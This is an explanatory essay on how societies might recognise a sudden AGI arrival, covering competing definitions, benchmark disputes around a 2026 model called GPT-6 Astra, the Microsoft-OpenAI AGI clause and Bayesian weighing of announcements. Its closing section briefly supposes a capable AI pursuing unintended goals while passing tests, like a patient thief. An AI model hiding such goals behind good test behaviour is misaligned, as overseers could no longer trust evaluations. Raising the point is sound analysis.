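# What a sudden, widely recognised arrival of AGI would do to societies and institutions

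## What "sudden" and "clearly recognised" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, from writing and programming to planning and diagnosis. Several companies have made building it their stated goal. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Much of the debate about AGI concerns when it will come and whether it will be safe, but a separate question is what societies would do if AGI arrived quickly and nearly everyone agreed that it had. Some people look forward to this because they think it would end the argument over whether AGI is real and let governments, firms and the public start responding. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "arrived", "quickly" and "agreed" mean, and each word can mean several things.

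### Two definitions that can disagree

The most quoted definition of AGI comes from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to do the work without a person directing every step.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results, to split general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics, long-term memory storage, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 points, and an AI must score all 100 to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27. GPT-5 (2025) scored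 57, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

A hypothetical system could meet one definition and fail the other. An AI with full marks in all ten domains and nothing more would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues. But like a well-educated adult new to a job as a tax litigator or a reservoir engineer, it would be worse at the work than the person who already holds the job, at least until it learned the trade. It would not outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it would not be AGI under OpenAI's Charter. Conversely, an AI that outperformed people at most paid work but couldn't keep a musical beat would be AGI under the Charter, but would score below 100 for Hendrycks and colleagues because their tests include rhythm. They acknowledge that their score concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation.

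Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns unfamiliar skills, and the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting an AI in small game-like worlds without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on that benchmark and needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step workflows, it scored 41.4 per cent. Someone who judges by skill learning could call Astra AGI, but that would be hard to justify under the Charter's definition. The 99.9 per cent score came from a set-up in which the model keeps its reasoning from one move to the next.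 Under the standard test, which wipes that reasoning after every move, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also denied that a saturated score proves AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out most of what makes the real world difficult, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran the exercise more systematically, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychometrics, skill learning or a ladder of capability levels, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions for lack of evidence that AI had replaced labour.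 One person did all the scoring, and newer models might well change the pattern, so the individual results are tentative. The general lesson, that two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, depends less on the scoring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over AGI dates to differing definitions. Some definitions do not mention abilities at all. A short survey by METR, which evaluates AI models, includes one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10 per cent annual growth in world GDP.

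The meaning of "superintelligence" is slightly more stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects any clear finish line for AGI, since abilities arrive unevenly, but uses "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, has a stricter definition: a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The study's AGI only has to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. The gap is so large that people who heard "AGI is here" and took it to mean superintelligence would be reacting to a different event from the one announced.

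### Capability, deployment and diffusion

"Arrival" also covers three events that can happen far apart in time. A capability exists once some system can do the task, perhaps only inside the company that trained it. Deployment happens when users get that system in a form they can work with. Diffusion happens as the technology spreads into actual use across firms, public bodies and households. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a company training the next version of a language model, somebody building a better legal research tool on it, and law firms adopting the tool en masse.

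Astra's capabilities existed for some time before almost anyone outside OpenAI could use or inspect them. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the level it calls "critical". On launch day only a limited set of organisations got access, with paying customers to follow within days, and the strongest cyber abilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Diffusion is slower still, and some researchers expect it to take decades.

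Which of these events counts as the arrival depends on the definition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose measuring capability by comparing AI systems with a broad sample of adults on ten mental faculties, but they warn that such testing is no substitute for trying a system in the workflow where people mean to use it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), argue that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world, although it appears to describe a system. In their example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let AI run large experiments on patients, which they won't, and no laboratory test of the AI could settle that. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AGI in the Charter's sense could arrive years after the system that makes it possible, with no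 change to the system in between.

They go further and hold that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for anyone's plans. That seems too strong. A declaration can change how investors, voters and rival governments act before the technology has had any effect, and in a sudden arrival those reactions might cause a good part of the trouble.

### Sudden compared with what?

An arrival of AGI is sudden in calendar time if the step from systems that clearly fall short to one that does not takes weeks or months. But institutions respond at different speeds. A stock exchange can suspend trading within minutes, while a parliament may need a year or two to pass a statute, and a school system even longer to change what it teaches. It is therefore more useful to call an arrival sudden for a particular institution if it is over before that institution can revise its rules and plans. An arrival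 that took eighteen months would be slow for the exchange and sudden for the schools. One that took weeks or months would be sudden for nearly every public body.

Whether an arrival seems sudden also depends on what people expected. The public learns the result of an election in a single night, but few people call the election sudden, because they knew the date in advance. An older survey of experts, which Aguilera Briones cites, put the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. An arrival in 2027 would surprise a ministry that had planned around the median, but not a laboratory that had been predicting it.

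Genewein and colleagues doubt that AGI would bring a single step change. They think a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology is a better description. That counts against a sudden arrival of the technology, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden public reaction, because public reaction can jump while the technology improves smoothly.

The argument for such a jump comes from a 2021 exchange between the AI alignment researchers Yudkowsky and Christiano about "takeoff speeds", meaning how abruptly AI's effects would go from modest to overwhelming. Christiano expected very powerful AI to emerge in a world that weaker AI had already shaken up. Yudkowsky answered that one can nearly always find a smooth precursor by looking for it, but that the precursor need not have had a proportionate effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical,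 it was almost critical. His example for public reaction was 11 September 2001. There had been no attack one-tenth as bad a year earlier that made news one-tenth as large. Even if some smaller attack had come first, the world's responses to the two were plainly not proportionate to their severity.

Gradual improvement in AI can cause sudden change because many decisions have thresholds. Suppose a hospital will let an AI read scans unsupervised once it makes fewer mistakes than the radiologists, who make four per hundred scans. An improvement from twenty mistakes to six changes nothing at the hospital, but an improvement from five to three changes its staffing plan. If many hospitals, insurers, editors and ministers have thresholds at roughly the same level, steady progress leads them to change course at about the same time. Yudkowsky used this point to support a far grimmer forecast about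 AI, but the point doesn't depend on that forecast.

### Recognised, and known to be recognised

Recognition comes in grades. At the lowest, many people believe that AGI has arrived, each of them perhaps privately. A stronger grade is that everyone also knows that the others believe it. Common knowledge is stronger than either: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In symbols, if *p* is "AGI has arrived" and *Ep* is "everyone knows that *p*", common knowledge is *Ep*, *EEp*, *EEEp* and all the rest together. (Strictly, nobody can know a falsehood. A public that wrongly agreed would have common belief, and would behave much the same.)

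The extra layers matter for joint action. Suppose two governments would each restrict AI training if and only if the other did. If each privately believes that AGI is here but suspects the other of doubting it, neither will restrict training. Even if each separately learns what the other believes, government A may still worry that B doesn't know about A's belief. In that case B would expect A not to act and would not act itself, so A doesn't act either. Unlike a pair of intelligence memos, a televised demonstration can remove this worry at every layer, because both governments see it and see each other see it.

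The arrival of AGI is recognised, in the ordinary sense, if most people and the main institutions accept that it has happened. This can fall short of common knowledge, but institutions tend to accept things publicly, which makes common knowledge more likely.

The events of September 2026 fell far short of a clearly recognised arrival. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and found that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch, OpenAI's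 chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Among people who follow the field, the disagreement itself became common knowledge. Much of the public may not have known there was a question. Early in 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* put the share of people who know what the letters stand for at 10 per cent.

AGI could arrive suddenly or gradually, and either kind of arrival could be clearly recognised or disputed, which gives four combinations. All the examples here are invented except the gradual, disputed one.

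| | Recognised | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | In March a laboratory releases a system that can do any desk job. By May rival laboratories, governments and most voters accept that it is AGI. | A laboratory announces overnight that an internal model now does all its staff's work, and lets nobody outside check. |
| **Gradual** | AI takes over one occupation after another for ten years, until nobody denies that it is AGI and nobody can name the date. | Autumn 2026: Brockman speaks of an "AGI era" that might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one". |

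The hope applies only to an arrival that is both sudden and clearly recognised, for which the atomic bomb is the usual comparison. An arrival that is sudden but disputed might become generally accepted after a year of argument, but institutions would by then have had a year to adapt or to entrench their positions.

### The hopeful argument

An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules that people use to settle matters together, such as a parliament, a court or a central bank. Trust is willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. An authority has legitimacy in the descriptive sense when people accept its right to decide, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Governance is the rules, bodies and practices people use to make, check and enforce decisions about AI.

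With these terms in place, the hope comes down to three premises:

1. Doubt about whether and when AGI will come is the main thing that stops societies acting well.
2. A clear, sudden arrival removes that doubt.
3. Institutions could then act in agreement.

The argument's last premise does not follow from the other two. Doubt could be the main obstacle to agreement without being the only one, and other obstacles, such as distrust or a dispute over who may decide, might be enough to block it. The argument still has appeal, because a recognised arrival would remove one source of disagreement. A legislator who expects AGI next year and one who expects it in 2060 can hardly agree on a budget for it.

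Yudkowsky mocked a similar hope in the same 2021 exchange. He wrote that people enjoy imagining that a big event will prove their side right and get all their favourite policies considered. His counterexample was Covid-19. Nobody in government doubted by then that the pandemic was real, yet in his view regulators still worked slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Governments did react in their own ways, but they did not even discuss the measures he thought obvious.

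## How an arrival could be recognised, and by whom

Governments could agree that Covid-19 was real partly because anyone with the right equipment could test for the virus, and laboratories in different countries could repeat each other's results. Nobody has an equivalent test for AGI. If people came to recognise it quickly and together, they would have to do so without one, and much of what they heard would come from companies with a lot to gain from a particular answer.

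### Why AGI might have no explosion

*AGI is not a milestone* is largely an argument against comparing AGI to the atomic bomb, which people who expect a clear arrival often have in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why a working bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. Success was observable, because nobody could doubt it after an explosion. The impact was also immediate, because the bomb contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then changed the balance of power between states. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They think no level of capability has special significance, so nothing would mark the day a system became AGI. They also think the economic effects would come only as the technology spread, which they expect to take decades.

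In 1942 a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction at the University of Chicago, but most of the world learned about atomic weapons more than two years later, from the headlines about Hiroshima. A company with an AGI on its own servers could, for a while, similarly have excellent evidence that outsiders can't see, and it might never have anything as convincing as a nuclear explosion to show them.

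Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing definitions of AGI don't provide a good test for it. They group the definitions by what a tester would have to examine: a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They find each kind either too strict or too weak.

The definition in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is based on impact. Some think it potentially very useful, because an AI that met it would unquestionably matter. But no laboratory can convincingly imitate every workplace, so nobody would know whether a system could do most paid work until firms had tried it on most paid work. By then, meeting the definition would only confirm a change that everyone had already experienced.

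Researchers who care about internals want to know whether a system understands cause and effect, reasons, plans and learns new skills the way people do. Nobody can observe this directly, so testers judge behaviour instead. The best-known test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine must pass as human in typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls that for decades people considered this nearly impossible and a strong indicator of AGI. Then developers built systems that could pass such tests, apparently without the humanlike internals the tests were meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor add that humanlike internals are too strict a requirement, because an AI that is superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others could transform society long before it resembled a person in every respect.

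Most definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Anyone can see whether a system has passed, but developers can raise its score on a fixed test without making it much more useful, so a pass is weak evidence of the usefulness people care about.

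People may not recognise AGI when they see it. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called it a "jagged AGI", and others thought the improvements marginal. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing shortly after the release, guess that each observer was thinking of a different field of work, and that the gap between general ability and useful ability varies enormously between fields. They conclude that people could only identify AGI in retrospect.

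This is a good argument that nobody could certify a system as AGI on launch day, but a weaker argument that AGI would go unrecognised. They criticise the impact definition because its answer comes late, and how late depends on how fast the effects come. Anyone who expects a new system to take over most office work within a year should also expect the Charter's definition to be visibly met within about a year. So the dispute over whether AGI would be observable is mostly about the speed of diffusion, and the two sides could agree on everything said above about tests.

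### Smoke and alarms

People can also see plain evidence and fail to act on it together. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) bases an argument about AI on a psychology experiment that shows this.

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes the psychologists let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students who were alone noticed the smoke after about 5 seconds, and 75 per cent reported it within four minutes. In groups of three, the first student to notice took over 20 seconds on average. Only one of the eight groups had reported the smoke by four minutes, and only three ever did. The other five stayed in the room even when the smoke was thick enough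 to make them cough.

Latané and Darley also put one student at a time in the room with actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and kept writing. One student in ten reported the smoke, and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes, according to the original paper as quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

If three students each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting smoke, independently of one another, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent, of groups. The actual figure was 38 per cent. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is worried but acts calm to avoid looking panicky, then checks how the others are reacting. They are acting calm for the same reason, so everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. Eight groups and ten students are too few for precise percentages, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations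 and thought the effect too large to be a fluke.

A fire alarm solves the problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. People leave the building even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false.

Yudkowsky claims that there will be many signs of AGI but nothing that serves as an alarm. Impressive results are ambiguous because people don't know in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the result mainly showed that a machine could play chess superbly using methods that were little use elsewhere. It showed only a little about progress towards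 AGI. Sceptics can interpret every new result the same way, and they will sometimes be right.

He also discussed what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was close. They would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with their current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI struck them as really smart in conversation. He thought that waiting for the last sign amounted to waiting until AGI was already there.

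Yudkowsky's argument is about warnings. He asked whether people could agree that AGI was coming, and left open that actual AGI might be more convincing than any sign of it. But if the arrival consists of another set of test results, the same ambiguity applies. People also respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, a gap in the analogy that a commenter on the essay pointed out. A society could in principle pick some fairly arbitrary advance in AI, announce beforehand that it will count as the alarm, and practise the response, but none has done so yet.

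### September 2026 as a test

The weeks around the release of GPT-6 Astra tested both arguments, because senior people in the industry said publicly that AGI had arrived, the first time they had said so about a model this strong.

OpenAI, which built Astra, was more careful with the term AGI than its admirers were. Sam Altman had just called the term poorly defined when, in an interview with Axios (2026) the day before the launch, he asked people to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming. The company's president, Greg Brockman, went further, telling reporters on 3 September, "I think we're there," though he left it to readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI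 launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried put in a headline.

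Three days later, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X, without qualification. The post passed 10 million views by the next morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's company, Nvidia, had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI's official account had not used the term. This was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

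On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Huang, who had 400,000 more chips on the way, could agree completely with Pachocki about what Astra can do without sharing his view that it was a reason to slow down.

Many people rejected the claim that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, offered in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, said that the evidence was not there yet. Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted that AGI had arrived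 but judged it not very good, and complained that Marcus and other independent critics kept raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

The most systematic attempt to check came from the AGI Society, which has its own academic journal and conference. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It then compares Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed since Turing, such as the coffee test (can a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar house?) and the employment test (can a machine do people's paid jobs?). Astra had done very well on some modern benchmarks, scoring 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It had done less well on others, including OSWorld 2.0,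 a test of computer use (72.6 per cent), and Humanity's Last Exam (57.2 per cent with tools). Astra had no direct result for several of the proposed abilities, and for Turing's imitation game the comparison relies on earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society raises another difficulty. Anyone who asks whether AGI has arrived has to decide whether it must all be in one system, and whether a system the public can't use counts. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified the proof. This is striking evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but much weaker evidence of what Astra can do, because another system found the proof.

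OpenAI also has a test that comes fairly close to its own definition of AGI. GDPval, published in 2025, measures performance on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The newsletter techtrenches.dev (2026) found that OpenAI left it out of both the launch announcement and the accompanying safety report, but concedes that the omission does not show that Astra falls short. A high score would have been limited evidence, since the tasks are one-off and a job goes on for months. Still, it could have helped the readers whom Brockman had invited to judge for themselves.

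Rival laboratories did not make the same claim. In October The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg. Both still placed AGI in the future, and neither is known as an AI sceptic. However, they have a commercial reason not to say that a competitor has reached AGI, just as Huang had a commercial reason to say that it had been reached.

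The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Sixteen months after o3, observers split in much the same way over a far stronger model. It also fits Yudkowsky's point about ambiguous evidence, most clearly in the case of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities it tests as exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. These seem like components of general intelligence, and OpenAI's previous best model had scored only 7.8 per cent. Astra came close to a perfect score under favourable conditions, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, still would not call that proof of AGI. That is probably the right judgement, but it meant that anyone relying on ARC-AGI-3 to signal AGI's arrival had to wait for another sign.

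September 2026 is a weak test of whether a clear arrival is possible at all, because OpenAI never made a formal declaration and Astra had not taken over most paid work. A system that had would give observers much more evidence. The episode does suggest that a famous person's announcement can reach millions within hours without serving as an alarm. Even investors seem to have been unmoved, judging by the headline of Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

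### The contract that needed an answer

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI required someone to decide whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and received rights to its technology, which were to lapse when OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements. At first, the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, which is difficult to enforce. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a later agreement had replaced it with a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

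A profit figure can at least be observed, but it defines AGI by a company's earnings. A narrow system with a good business model might qualify, while a highly capable one that OpenAI gave away would not.

Fortune (2025) reported that before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, although it stood to gain from declaring that it had. Under the new agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to the models and products through 2032, even if AGI came earlier. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would apply.

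The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the clause, and Brockman's remark about contracts at the launch is consistent with that reading.

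Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came 129 days after the change. techtrenches.dev finds the sequence suspicious but admits that dates can't establish a motive. The change may also have made Brockman's statement more credible, because a declaration could have saved OpenAI a lot of money under the old terms but saved it nothing under the new ones. However, the companies had also abolished the only panel that was due to check such a statement, and other incentives to make one remained. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that AI companies would have enormous reasons to call some system AGI, because their valuations, market share and ability to hire might all depend on it.

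### How much an announcement is worth

An announcement from an interested party is still evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives an idea of how strong that evidence is. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain company has built AGI. The company has a motive to announce it. If the claim is true, it will announce with a probability of 90 per cent, and if the claim is false, it will announce anyway with a probability of 30 per cent. The listener now hears the announcement. The probability that AGI is here and the company announces it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that AGI is not here and the company announces it regardless is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The listener's new belief is the first figure as a share of the two together:

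0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 43 per cent.

The announcement more than doubles the listener's belief but still leaves it below one half. Now suppose an independent panel examines the system, and that it confirms 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. The same calculation gives the other results.

| What the listener learns | Chance of this if AGI is here | Chance of this if it is not | Belief afterwards |
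|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 20% |
| The company announces AGI | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| The panel confirms AGI | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81% | 1.5% | 93% |

The panel's judgement is much stronger evidence than the company's because the panel rarely accepts a false claim, though it is no better than the company at recognising true ones.

The last row depends on the panel and the company making their mistakes independently. They would not be independent if the panel saw only demonstrations chosen by the company and so made its mistakes in the same cases. At the extreme, the panel accepts a false claim only when the company has made it, and both say yes to exactly the same true claims. The company's announcement then adds nothing to the panel's verdict, and belief rises only to 82 per cent.

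A speaker's record also matters. A listener who thought Huang's first declaration of 2026 was wrong might raise their estimate of the chance of a false announcement from 30 to 60 per cent. His second declaration would then raise their belief that AGI had arrived from 20 to only 27 per cent. Someone who thought AI companies would announce AGI whether or not they had it would stay at 20 per cent.

People also start with different levels of confidence. With both pieces of evidence from the table, a listener who began at 60 per cent ends up at 99, while one who began at 2 per cent ends up at 52. They are still nearly 50 points apart, and the second is close to undecided. The example also assumes that everybody means the same thing by "AGI". If the panel certifies a system under the Charter's definition and a listener has Hassabis's in mind, the panel's 5 per cent error rate applies to a different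 question from the listener's.

### What would come closest

Agreeing on a test before anyone knows which systems will pass would remove that last problem. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, have named ten very different tasks and specified that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The list is useful mainly because they committed themselves in advance. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* suggests a "Turing-AGI Test" in which judges can design any task and do not reveal it beforehand to the AI or the person it is compared with. That would make it hard for developers to train for the test, but it would leave a good deal to the judges. A test of this kind could become an alarm in Yudkowsky's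 sense if governments and rival laboratories publicly signed up to it and said what they would do when a system passed. Without such commitments, people who dislike the result can dismiss it, as they did with chess.

Independent verifiers would help even without a perfect test. They would need to control the test conditions as well as see the results, because the same model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the set-up. A committee of economists does a similar job for recessions in the United States, deciding when they begin and end. Its definition involves judgement, and it usually announces a recession months after the start, yet most people accept its dates, partly because its members gain nothing from one answer or the other. An AGI panel would need similar standing, as well as access to unreleased systems. No panel has either at present. The US government did review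 Astra before its release, but under a voluntary framework.

The most convincing evidence would be effects too large to dispute. For example, within a single quarter, several of the largest insurers, banks and law firms might hand over most of their office work to one AI system and keep operating normally, with their accounts open to inspection. Critics could still object to the word "AGI", but few people would wait for that dispute to be settled. This would be the closest equivalent to the bomb's explosion, and no panel would have to confirm it. But the system would have to spread through those firms within weeks or months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion is slow, such effects would come years after the system itself, and people would have to rely on tests and verifiers agreed on beforehand to recognise a sudden arrival.

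## What recognition would leave uncertain

Even if the most convincing evidence appeared, and laboratories, governments and the public all accepted within a few months that AGI had arrived, they might still know little about what would happen next. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in an essay quoted by Nairametrics that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here".

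### Risk, deep uncertainty and disagreement about values

People use "uncertain" to describe different situations. Under risk, they can list the possible outcomes and agree on their probabilities. A car insurer, for example, doesn't know which of its customers will crash this year, but it can estimate roughly how many will from long records. Under deep uncertainty, people have no agreed probabilities, and sometimes no agreed list of outcomes, usually because nothing similar has happened before or because experts hold rival theories of how the thing works. People can also disagree about values even when they agree on every probability. Two voters might agree that a policy will make their town richer and more crowded, and still vote differently on it.

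Each of these calls for a different response. People can measure a risk and insure against it. Under deep uncertainty, they do better with plans that work tolerably well under several theories and with decisions they can reverse. More data will not end a disagreement about values, so people have to vote, bargain or leave each other alone. At least five questions, not all of the same type, would remain after a clear arrival of AGI, although the hopeful argument treats doubt about AGI as a single thing that the arrival would remove.

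### Five questions an arrival leaves open

People could agree that AGI had arrived and still not know how reliably it worked outside tests. Suppose a hospital group tries the system on 300 old cases and it makes no dangerous mistakes. A system that made such mistakes in 1 per cent of cases would have about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the group can't comfortably rule out a 1 per cent rate. Over a million cases a year, that rate would mean 10,000 dangerous mistakes. More testing would narrow the range of plausible rates and could in time turn this uncertainty into an ordinary risk, but only if future cases resemble the tested ones. Patients hide things, and fraudsters learn what the system overlooks. Thousands of copies may also make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of doctors rarely do. People would know more if they had recognised AGI through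 months of real use rather than benchmarks, but mainly about the kinds of work it had already been doing.

**How fast will its successors improve?** The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". But progress after the same first system could speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first successor takes 12 months. If each new generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two successors take 9 months and just under 7. If it needs 2.5 times as much, they take 15 months and nearly 19.

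Even researchers who assume that AGI arrives disagree about how fast the economy would then grow. The literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of "explosive" economic growth by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a forecast of AI takeoff, a paper on how "weak links" tame the growth explosion, and an article whose title calls for experiments to settle the debate. Even short-term forecasts go wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses predictions about AI that its author made for the year in mid-January. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too cautious.

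**Does it pursue the goals its developers intended?** Definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and a very capable system can pursue goals its developers never wanted. Good wrote that people would not have to invent anything after the first such machine, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. The tests that convinced everyone of its abilities would be poor evidence of its goals. A manager who watches a cashier give the right change learns little about whether the cashier is honest, because a patient thief would do the same. To tell them apart, an observer needs situations in which they would behave differently, or some way to inspect their reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist had warned about this gap in September 2026.

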